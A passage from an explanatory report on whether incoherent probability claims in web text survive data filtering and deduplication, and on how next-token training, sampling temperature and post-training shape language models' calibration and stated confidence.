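- **Outcomes that can happen together.** Fourteen NFL teams reach the playoffs, so the chances of all 32 teams should add up to 1,400%.
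- **Different events.** The Probly newsletter that gave the Ravens an 84.2% chance of winning also gave 78.6% for a bet on them in the first half. These are separate events.
- **Different periods.** A company can have a 3% chance of bankruptcy within one year and a 5% chance within two.
- **New information.** The playoff model that Bhanpuri, in *NFL playoff picture*, describes updates its probabilities every five minutes during games, so two copies of one page can differ without contradiction.
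- **Deliberate errors.** Textbooks print incoherent probabilities as exercises, and characters in fiction can be bad at arithmetic.
- **Several speakers.** A news article may quote two experts who disagree.

False alarms matter especially if incoherent claims are rare. Suppose that 1% of pages contain such a claim, and that a program catches 90% of those pages but also flags 2% of the others. It would flag 2.9% of all pages, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Researchers would need to check a sample by hand and correct the estimated total, much as Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' errors.

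The measured share of incoherent pages would also depend on which pages are included in the total. Suppose 2% of pages state any probability, and a tenth of those are incoherent. Incoherent pages would then make up 0.2% of the web but 10% of the pages from which a model could learn how people state probabilities. The second figure is more relevant to calibration, and it could change considerably once developers filter the text and remove duplicates.

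Even a careful count of this kind would miss random figures if a template made them add up to 100%. Catching those would require comparing thousands of a site's old forecasts with what happened. That is feasible for football matches and share prices, where the results are public, but much harder for most other claims.

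## Do filtering and deduplication remove these pages before training?

Developers discard most web text before training, using programs that remove spam, repeated text and pages that look badly written. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied two published sets of filters to a sample of Common Crawl. One set left 13% of the text and the stricter one left 2.1%.

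Leading companies rarely publish their pipelines, so the evidence comes from open ones. None of the pipelines described here checks whether probabilities agree with each other. They therefore keep or remove a page like the Northgate preview for other reasons, such as its layout or its resemblance to other pages. Suppose the preview is now 200 words long, and its site uses the same template for every match and changes only the names and numbers.

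### Addresses, layout and language

A pipeline usually filters pages by web address first. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them pornographic. Only 1,365 entries are in its online casino category, so a small football site would probably get through.

Another program then extracts the main text and is meant to leave out menus and advertisements. According to *ReScraper* (2026), the usual extraction programs rely on hand-written rules and give inconsistent results across page layouts, and their output still contains template text. A table of percentages might therefore appear in one dataset and be missing from another. Extraction could also make a coherent page incoherent. If it lost the row with the chance of a draw, the remaining chances of a win and a defeat would add up to less than 100%.

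A language classifier then removes pages that don't seem to be in the right language. The preview is in plain English, so it passes.

### Rules about lines and repetition

The next filters apply simple rules to the text itself, removing pages that are very short, contain too many symbols or repeat the same lines and phrases. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models, reports that its address, language and text rules together removed 84.6% of an initial 252.6 billion web documents.

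Ordinary prose usually passes quality filters, whether a person or a machine wrote it. He et al. applied the quality rules of Dolma, another open dataset, when searching for websites full of machine-generated text. About 85% of the English pages with at least 200 tokens passed. When they identified a site as mostly machine-written, they based that judgment on pages that had passed. The Northgate preview would probably pass too, because it has full sentences and varied wording.

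A few filtering rules do look at numbers. RefinedWeb drops lines made up only of digits, and *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, drops lines that are mostly numbers. But these rules only measure how much of a line is numerical. "A 65% chance of winning, a 30% chance of a draw and a 40% chance of defeat" is mostly words, so neither rule would remove it.

### How deduplication finds near-copies

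Deduplication is the step most likely to remove template pages. Exact deduplication removes only identical copies, so a page that differs by a single team name stays in. Many pipelines find near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two pages share.

A 200-word page contains 196 overlapping sequences of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters the five sequences that contain it. If two pages differ in three widely separated words, 15 sequences on each page are different and 181 are shared. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences on the two pages together:

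181 ÷ (181 + 15 + 15) = 181/211 = 0.86.

If eight separate words differ, the similarity falls to 156/236, or 0.66.

Comparing every pair of pages on the web this way would take far too long. MinHash instead uses hash functions, which turn each word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. For each function, the program keeps only the smallest number on a page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, s. This is because the smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the two pages have it in common only if it comes from a sequence that appears on both.

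Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions and sorted the results into 14 buckets of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. The chance of agreement in one bucket is s⁸, so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

For the two examples, this gives about 99% and 41%. A template that repeats the team names often is less likely to survive than a single comparison suggests, because a template site has thousands of pages and each page has many possible matches. Penedo and colleagues also join matches into clusters and keep one page at random from each. If page A matches page B and B matches page C, all three belong to one cluster.

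The table shows what this means for a very large set of pages made from one template, assuming that the changed words are far apart and different on every page.

| Changed words out of 200 | Similarity of two pages | Chance that two pages match | Share of pages that match no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 41% | 9% |
| 12 | 0.53 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 95% |

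The last column is calculated from the text that all the pages share. Two pages match if, in the same bucket, all eight of their smallest numbers come from this fixed text. With eight changed words, 156 of a page's 196 sequences are fixed, so the chance that one of its buckets comes entirely from fixed text is (156/196)⁸, or 16%. A page escapes if this happens in none of its 14 buckets, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.16)¹⁴, or 9%.

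Survival therefore depends heavily on how much of the template changes from page to page. A preview that mentions each team four times and prints four percentages differs in about 12 places, and almost half of its pages could remain, though in practice fewer would because pages about the same team share more text. Even a low survival rate can leave many pages. A site with daily share forecasts could publish 1.8 million pages in a year, and a 9% survival rate would leave about 160,000 of them.

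MinHash catches some numerical templates. One of the eight largest clusters in RefinedWeb, each covering hundreds of thousands of documents, consisted of daily pages from the film site Box Office Mojo. MinHash is much less useful against a site that has a language model write each preview from scratch, because those pages would share few five-word sequences, though they may make the same kinds of errors.

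Some pipelines also remove repeated passages within otherwise different pages. RefinedWeb deletes every copy of a repeated passage longer than 50 tokens. On a template page, this could cut the fixed introduction and leave the sentences with changing percentages. Olmo 3 keeps at least one copy of each repeated passage but also removes short pieces of text between longer repeated ones, so a percentage between two standard paragraphs could disappear with them.

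### When deduplication helps

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study of deduplication, used MinHash with 9,000 hash functions, in 450 buckets of 20, to find documents with a similarity of at least 0.8. RefinedWeb's developers adopted the same settings and cite the study for the finding that duplicates encourage models to memorize text instead of learning general patterns. In one of their own small experiments, removing duplicates raised a model's average score on three benchmarks from 43.5 to 47.1.

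Penedo and colleagues later found that deduplication can remove too much text. They first removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of the web taken between 2013 and 2024, starting with the newest and comparing each older snapshot with those already processed. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots but barely improved the models.

To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Useful pages often reappear in later crawls, so text that appears only in an old snapshot can be of poor quality.

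Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing enormous clusters of duplicates, and that removing small ones can do harm. A page can stay in the dataset once per snapshot, up to 96 times in total, and so can one page from a group that shares a template.

More recent pipelines control how often documents repeat. Olmo 3's exact deduplication reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced those to 9.8 billion. Its developers later repeated the documents that scored highest for quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a Portuguese dataset that keeps one page per cluster and records a weight that grows with the cluster's size. Developers can use this weight to repeat the page during training. The weight is capped because very large clusters are often spam, but a medium-sized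 template site could regain some of the influence that deduplication removed.

### What quality classifiers reward

Developers often score the pages that remain after these steps with a quality classifier, a small model that rates how closely a page resembles examples they consider good. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, taken from a collection of instructions and answers for AI assistants and from popular posts on a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. Keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages produced better models than keeping 15% or 20%.

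This classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles a clear explanation. A routine match preview may score poorly, but one written as an answer to "What are Northgate's chances of winning?" might score higher. The classifier, built with fastText, bases its score on the words and short phrases in a page, so changing Northgate's 40% chance of defeat to 5% would make the three chances add up to 100% but probably have almost no effect on the score.

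Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a focus on knowledge suitable for schoolchildren. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and raised models' scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also reduced the share of pages about business, finance and entertainment, which probably removed many dubious forecasts along with good ones. Llama 3 might have detected an error such as three chances adding up to 135%, but it was prompted to rate educational value.

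A classifier can therefore reduce incoherent probability language without detecting it, if such language is common on the kinds of page it rejects. It would remove less from the kinds it favours. An educational article about a disease could give contradictory risks and still score highly because it explains the disease clearly.

Olmo 3's filtering might keep more match previews than these classifiers would. Its developers sorted pages into 24 topics before ranking them by quality, so they compared previews with pages on similar subjects rather than with science textbooks. But they then gave more weight to topics such as science and software.

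Some newer pipelines, including the one for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, use a language model to rewrite web pages. ReScraper describes a system that rewards the rewriting model for staying faithful to the original. A faithful rewrite of the Northgate preview could improve the prose and keep all three incompatible percentages.

### Machine-text detectors as quality filters

Another possible filter is software that detects machine-written text. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) found that such detectors could identify badly written pages without training on pages labeled for quality. They applied detectors for text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to 500 million English web pages.

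To check the scores, the researchers selected 105 long pages, 35 each from the bottom, middle and top of the detector's range. Two people rated each page as incomprehensible or illogical, understandable but poorly written, or well written. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.74 for scores from OpenAI's detector and 0.45 for those from a filter trained on spam emails. The correlation would probably be lower for a random sample, because pages from the extremes are easier to tell apart.

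The pages that looked most like machine text included bad translations, lists of search keywords and sites selling student essays. Some may have come from software, but few could have come from GPT-2, which was only a year old. The method worked because GPT-2's writing and bad web pages had similar flaws.

This is unlikely to work as well now, because current models write fluently. Detectors also often mistake text that language models have memorized for machine output, which is why He and colleagues' method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. Even a perfect detector would only identify whether a person or a language model wrote a page, and either can publish incoherent probabilities.

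### Valid forecasts can disappear too

Filters can also remove good probability text. Consider a coherent and well-calibrated weather page that shows each day's forecast on four lines:

> Monday
> Light rain
> 12
> Chance of rain 40%

RefinedWeb's rules drop lines that contain a single word or only digits, and remove the whole document if those lines hold more than 5% of its words. They would remove the weather page, because "Monday" and "12" are two of its eight words, or 25%. The page would also fail two of Penedo and colleagues' rules, which remove documents if at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters or if at most 12% end in punctuation. The incoherent Northgate preview is written in full sentences and would pass all of these rules.

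This is only one invented layout, and nobody appears to have measured how many valid forecasts pipelines lose. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) note more generally in *FinerWeb-10BT* that traditional filtering rules often miss low-quality text and sometimes remove valuable content. They instead had a language model label individual lines in 20,000 documents. A similar system could look for contradictory percentages, but only if its developers instructed it to.

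A weather site that writes its forecasts in sentences would pass the layout rules, but deduplication might then remove some of its pages. The forecast "There is a 40% chance of rain on Monday" is useful partly because it appears on many days and rain follows on about 40% of them. Keeping only one copy of each near-identical page removes most of that record.

Exact deduplication can keep more pages from inconsistent sites than from consistent ones. If a site publishes the same preview ten times with Northgate's chance always at 65%, deduplication removes nine copies, but if the site picks a new percentage each time, all ten pages can stay. MinHash would catch most of these pages if only the percentage changed, but would miss more as the number of random figures grew.

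Developers might not notice such effects, because they choose filters by how well the resulting models perform on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues used eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and common sense, all of which score whether the model picks the right answer but not whether its confidence is justified.

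## What should next-token training do with contradictory probability claims?

Filtering removes some pages with incoherent probability claims, but the ones it misses enter pretraining with the rest of the text. The pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting the number on the page, whether or not it is right.

In a simplified web, every page previews a football match and gives the home side's chance of winning. The true chance is 90% in half of the matches and 10% in the other half, and the team news on each page shows which. Informed writers produce 60% of the pages and print the true chance. A template produces the other 40% and prints "90%" or "10%" at random.

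On pages about a strong home side, "90%" therefore appears 80% of the time, on all of the informed pages and half of the template pages. A model that gives "90%" a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50 at that point in the text, the lowest possible. Giving the correct figure a higher probability than its frequency on these pages raises the loss. A model that gave "90%" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of 0.93, because the penalty would be large whenever the template printed "10%".

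### A weighted average of sources

The 0.8 comes from a general formula for the predictions with the lowest loss:

p(number | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(number | context, s)

The context is the text so far, and s is a source that might have produced it. The formula multiplies the chance that the text comes from each source by the chance that the source would print the number, then adds the results. For a strong home side, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

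Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the simplest case, in which every source is equally likely whatever the context. They assumed unlimited training data and a model that can fit any pattern. More generally, the model has to infer the source from the text, and *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the best predictor as one that weights each possible source by how well it explains the text so far.

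A trained network may not reach this ideal. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how close small networks come by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences from three families of sources, without revealing which family produced each sequence. After four tokens, the loss of four-layer models was within about 0.005 bits of the ideal. In another test, the sequences had a structure that the symbols did not directly reveal. Two-layer models did slightly worse than an ideal predictor that ignored this structure, and only eight-layer models with more training came close to the best possible result. These sequences used at most 64 symbols, and web text is far messier. The formula is probably a good guide when sources are easy to tell apart, but less reliable when their differences are subtle.

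### Sampling a number or choosing the likeliest

Suppose first that nothing on the page distinguishes the informed writers from the template. Language models usually produce text by sampling, which means picking each token at random according to its probability. Over 1,000 matches, the football model would write these numbers on average:

| True chance of a home win | Model writes "90%" | Model writes "10%" |
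|---|---|---|
| 90% (500 matches) | 400 | 100 |
| 10% (500 matches) | 100 | 400 |

The home side wins 360 of the 400 matches in the top left cell and 10 of the 100 below it, so it wins 370 (74%) of the 500 matches labelled "90%". By the same arithmetic, it wins 26% of the matches labelled "10%". The ECE is 0.16, even though the template is not biased toward high or low numbers.

These results look like overconfidence because the stated numbers are more extreme than the outcomes. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, explain that random error in people's estimates also contributes to apparent overconfidence when researchers group the estimates by the number stated. When researchers instead average the estimates for events with the same true chance, random error looks like underconfidence. For example, when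 matches have a true chance of 90%, the football model's numbers average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%, which is too cautious. A study that finds a model overconfident at "90%" may therefore have detected random error rather than a tendency to exaggerate.

Sampling also makes the model contradict itself. Suppose that pages give the chance that the home side *won't* win with the same mixture of informed and random figures, and that someone asks the model separately for the chance of a win and the chance of no win. Its two answers add up to 100% in 68% of cases, to 180% in another 16%, and to 20% in the remaining 16%.

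All of this disappears if the model always writes its most likely number. It then writes "90%" for every strong home side and "10%" for every weak one, so it is perfectly calibrated and its answers to the two questions always agree. Most systems have a setting called temperature that lets developers choose something in between. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the football model's 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, and the home side wins 85% of the matches labelled "90%". As T approaches zero, the probability that the model writes its most likely number approaches 1.

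Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures can remove random errors in this way, and tested the idea with chess. They trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1000. At a temperature close to zero, it played at about 1500.

However, a low temperature can't supply missing information. If the team news didn't reveal which side was strong, the model would be equally likely to write "90%" or "10%", and the home side would win half of the matches either way. The calibrated figure would be 50%, which doesn't appear on any page in the example.

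### Recognizing the source

Now suppose that the template always opens with a phrase that no informed writer uses. The best prediction after that phrase is an even split between "90%" and "10%". On every other page, the best prediction is the true chance, so the template's noise doesn't affect it. Training also rewards the model for telling the two kinds of page apart, because doing so lowers the average penalty from 0.50 to 0.28.

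Real clues are less reliable. If the phrase appears on 90% of the template's pages and 10% of the informed ones, a page without it still has a 7% chance of coming from the template. Among matches that a sampling model labels "90%", the home side wins 87% on pages without the phrase and 56% on pages with it.

A page's earlier figures can also help a model infer the page's source. If each page previews several matches, a single "10%" for a strong home side rules out an informed writer. After three correct figures, the chance that the page comes from the template falls from 40% to 8%. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed this kind of inference to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. The effect of incoherent text could therefore be easier to contain when the incoherence is obvious. Northgate's 135% is good evidence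 that the next figure on the page will be unreliable, but a random figure that happens to add up provides no such evidence.

A question to a chatbot has few of these clues. "How likely are Northgate to win?" comes with no page layout or earlier forecasts, so the weights in the formula depend on which kinds of training text the question resembles. It may not resemble any of them closely. Feder and Urbanke tested trained models on sequences from outside the training family. As the theory predicted, the models kept processing these sequences as if they came from inside the family. In one version of the test, the loss after 1,024 tokens was still 2.3 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source. Context helps only if the model has learned an interpretation that fits it. Experiments are needed to measure how well language models judge the reliability of real sources.

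### Random and biased noise

The template's errors cancel because they are random. A site that wanted every tip to sound like a sure thing might instead print "95%" on every page. A sampling model that can't recognize the template would then write "95%" for 40% of matches, and the home side would win only half of those. The model's other figures would be accurate.

With 40% bad pages, choosing the likeliest number still works, because 60% of pages print the true chance. This changes when the bad pages become a majority:

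| Share of bad pages | What they print | ECE when sampling | ECE with the likeliest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | "90%" or "10%" at random | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% | Always "95%" | 0.18 | 0 |
| 60% | "90%" or "10%" at random | 0.24 | 0 |
| 60% | Always "95%" | 0.27 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the model writes "95%" for every match, whether the home side is strong or weak. Random noise can't cause this, however common it is. Even if 90% of pages gave random figures, the true figure would appear on 55% of the pages about each kind of match and would still be the most likely.

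Biased noise doesn't always need a majority to change the likeliest number either, because informed writers rarely agree on an exact figure. Suppose 40% of pages print "95%", and the other 60% come from informed writers who split evenly between 88%, 90% and 92%. Each of their figures appears on only 20% of pages, so "95%" is the likeliest number. Zhou and colleagues counted percentages in the Pile and found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%, which makes this a realistic concern, although many of those figures weren't probabilities.

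Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same dependence on independent errors in an experiment with made-up facts. They trained GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts and made different errors from the others. When the model always chose its most likely token, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't correct when most people hold them.

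The number of incoherent web pages may therefore matter less than whether they err in the same direction. A thousand sites that copied one exaggerated figure could teach a model that figure instead of the correct one, while the same number of sites with different random templates would mostly make its estimates less precise.

### Why answer probabilities end up calibrated

Even so, the probabilities that base models assign to answers are often well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that on a certain group of questions, a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60%, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the average loss by about 0.02. Training that minimizes the loss should find such an easy improvement, and the model is calibrated once no improvement of this kind remains.

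The argument has three steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the first, that a model's answer probabilities are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment like the one from 70% to 60% would lower its loss. An earlier paper on yes-or-no predictions, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), covers models that are only close to perfectly calibrated. It shows that the amount by which simple adjustments could still lower the loss sets both an upper and a lower bound on the calibration error.

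The second step is the assumption, only partly proven, that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. The third step concerns when an adjustment is easy to learn. A language model generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to start adjusting at the first token, before the wording is fixed as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, which doesn't require identifying the correct one.

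This leads to predictions that Nakkiran and colleagues tested in more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

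The results were worse with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard maths problem before working through it, so the third step fails. Base models became *under*confident in these tests. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

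Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated too, mostly through overconfidence. The theory doesn't predict good calibration for them, because many developers use training methods that don't minimize cross-entropy loss. A version of the model Mistral-7B trained further on example replies, still with cross-entropy loss, stayed fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the replies that people or other models prefer.

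Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They gave base models from the Qwen2.5 family a little extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to school maths problems. The easier this was for a model, the better calibrated its original answers tended to be. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though it is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style.

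The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. A model trained on a mixture of sources can be calibrated on each source separately if it can distinguish them. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions are not a typical sample of the training text.

### Why this doesn't cover stated confidence

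Nakkiran and colleagues do not cover stated confidence, and the football example shows why their theorem can't simply be extended to it. The theorem allows any grouping of a model's outputs, so in principle one could group them by the percentage they contain. Calibration would then mean that when the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.8, the training text prints "90%" in 80% of such cases. The football model meets this standard perfectly, yet the home side wins only 74% of the matches it labels "90%", because the theorem compares the model with the text rather than with match results. Text usually names the capital of Australia correctly, so a model that matches the text also does well when someone checks its answers. But a model can match the probabilities printed in the text and still be wrong about how often the events happen.

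Even accurate text can teach a model to state the wrong confidence. Suppose that on a forum about the birthplaces of obscure musicians, only people who know the subject reply. They write "I'm 90% sure", and they are right 90% of the time. A model trained on the forum learns the style of these replies but not every musician's birthplace. Asked about a musician it has no information on, it might spread its probability evenly over ten plausible towns. Its answer probability of 10% is calibrated, since the answer is right one time in ten. But when the model states its confidence, the most likely continuation is "I'm 90% sure". That figure matched the forum members' accuracy, and their posts contain no information about how often the model is right.

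A model could still learn to base its stated confidence on its own answer probabilities, if that helped it predict text. But stated confidence seems to come from a separate assessment of the finished answer, so low loss on the answer doesn't guarantee that the assessment is accurate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just before the answer, which directly produces the answer's first token, explained only about 20% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated. Activity just after the answer explained about 75%.

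### Errors from error-free text

Bad pages are not the only possible cause of confident errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument turns a model into a test of truth. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. If the model can't tell valid statements from errors in this test, it will also produce errors when it writes:

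error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements appear in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that cross-entropy loss tends to keep δ small because, if δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same argument.

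Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in its training data. With no information, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the test labels every date as an error. The true date makes up half of the test, so 50% of the test is misclassified. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right one time in 365, but almost every birthday it states is false.

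Kalai and colleagues also link a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to how often those facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many others the text left out. This result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, each has only one wording, and the model is calibrated. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the number of false statements.

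A model's confident mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it learned from bad pages. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as a further cause, but they don't analyse it formally. Their formula gives a minimum error rate, and they expect real text to push the rate higher.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues don't consider false statements inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The usual scoring discourages this, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. This is true whatever text the model was trained on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used all-or-nothing scoring like this.

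As a remedy, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, give one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. With a 95% chance, it would expect to score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

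The effect of this kind of scoring on a model depends on how closely its developers tune it to such tests during post-training. The argument is also about whether a model answers at all, and applies less directly to the probabilities it states. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that adds "I'm 99% sure" to every answer gets the same score as one that gives the same answers with accurate confidence.

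## What happened when models were trained on noisy or contradictory text?

Apparently no one has published an experiment that involved pretraining models on different amounts of incoherent probability language and then measuring their calibration. Researchers have added known amounts of random words, contradictory answers and junk tweets to training text, but most of them measured loss or accuracy. None of their models had more than 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's largest models. In one small experiment, researchers scrambled confidence figures, but not during pretraining.

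### Scrambled confidence figures

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, but only 57.2% of the answers were right. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 further questions ten times each and, for each question, converted the number of correct answers into a confidence figure, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

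Cacioli then fine-tuned copies of the model, training them further on a small, specialised dataset. One copy learned from the model's most common answer to each question, followed by the matching figure. Another learned from the same answers with the figures shuffled among the questions, so a figure had no connection to the answer before it. The shuffled figures resemble those from a website template that picks its percentages at random.

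Cacioli measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 new questions. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so an uninformative signal scores 0.5. The original model scored 0.554, and the copy trained on matching figures scored 0.774. The copy trained on shuffled figures scored 0.501, so it had lost the little information that the original model's stated confidence contained.

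The gain from matching figures came only on a second attempt. In Cacioli's preregistered version, the training set included only questions the model usually answered correctly, so nearly all the confidence figures were high. The model learned to state high confidence almost every time, and its score fell to 0.509. Accurate figures weren't enough, because the model also needed examples where low confidence was justified.

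The experiment is limited evidence about web text. It measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration. Even the successful copy stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. More importantly, every training example contained a confidence figure. In pretraining, such figures are a tiny part of the text, and good ones are mixed with bad ones.

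### Meaningless text

Much larger tests have used meaningless text. Mohri and colleagues started with 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text. They added documents of random letter strings to some copies. They added word-shuffled web documents to others, in amounts up to eight times the original text. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on these mixtures and measured the loss on clean text.

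The smallest model did worse with any amount of junk text. Larger models recovered if they trained for long enough. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every mixture with shuffled documents, except the one with the most, eventually reached a lower loss than the model trained on the original text alone. Shuffled documents still contain some information, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" tend to appear in the same document. The random strings contain none, but they also did less harm to larger models.

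Mohri and colleagues suspect that larger models learn to tell junk from ordinary text, which keeps the junk from affecting their other predictions. This fits well with the result for a document's first token, which a model must predict before it can tell whether the words that follow are in order. The model trained with added shuffled text lost its advantage on that token, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to do better there. A short question to a chatbot is a milder case of the same problem because it also gives few clues to the source.

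They also warn about a different kind of bad text, which is false but looks just like good text. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will presumably learn the wrong capital. To see how common such text is, they searched web pages for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had an AI model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting and 0.23 contradicting pages. The ratio of contradicting to supporting pages was even lower in the other three subjects.

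The Northgate preview is closer to the Copenhagen sentence than to shuffled words, because its prose is fluent and its figures appear where an informed writer would put them. The reassuring page counts may not apply to it. Thousands of pages give the right capital of France, but few may forecast a minor football match. The pages that Mohri and colleagues used also date from before 2023, and little web text was AI-generated then.

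In their small-scale tests, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. They predict the same result for all of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. If developers eventually stopped filtering for this reason, they would also lose whatever accidental protection their filters give against incoherent probability language.

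### Noise the model can't recognize

Two experiments that trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the same public collection of web text show that the harm from noise depends heavily on whether the model can distinguish it from real text. In one, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random token sequences as 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Their mathematical explanation assumes that random sequences and real text never overlap, so a model can learn one without worsening its predictions for the other.

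In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) substituted random tokens for some of the tokens that a model was trained to predict. When half of the target tokens were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they describe as a modest increase. The probability that the model typically gave the correct next token, though, fell by about half, from about 5.7% to 2.8%.

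This is almost exactly what we would expect if the model learned the clean text perfectly well but couldn't tell which tokens would be random. Its best prediction would then give half of the probability to the real continuation and spread the other half over the whole vocabulary. Halving the probability of every correct token adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, and the observed rise was 0.72. By the same reasoning, 20% unrecognizable noise would raise a loss of 2.87 by 0.22, or about 8%. Ru and colleagues saw a rise of about 1%, but their noise was easy to recognize.

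If this explanation is right, the noise seriously damaged calibration on clean text. A word that should have had a probability of 80% would get about 40%. It would usually still be the model's top prediction, so accuracy would barely change. Peng and Jin didn't measure calibration, so this is an inference from the loss.

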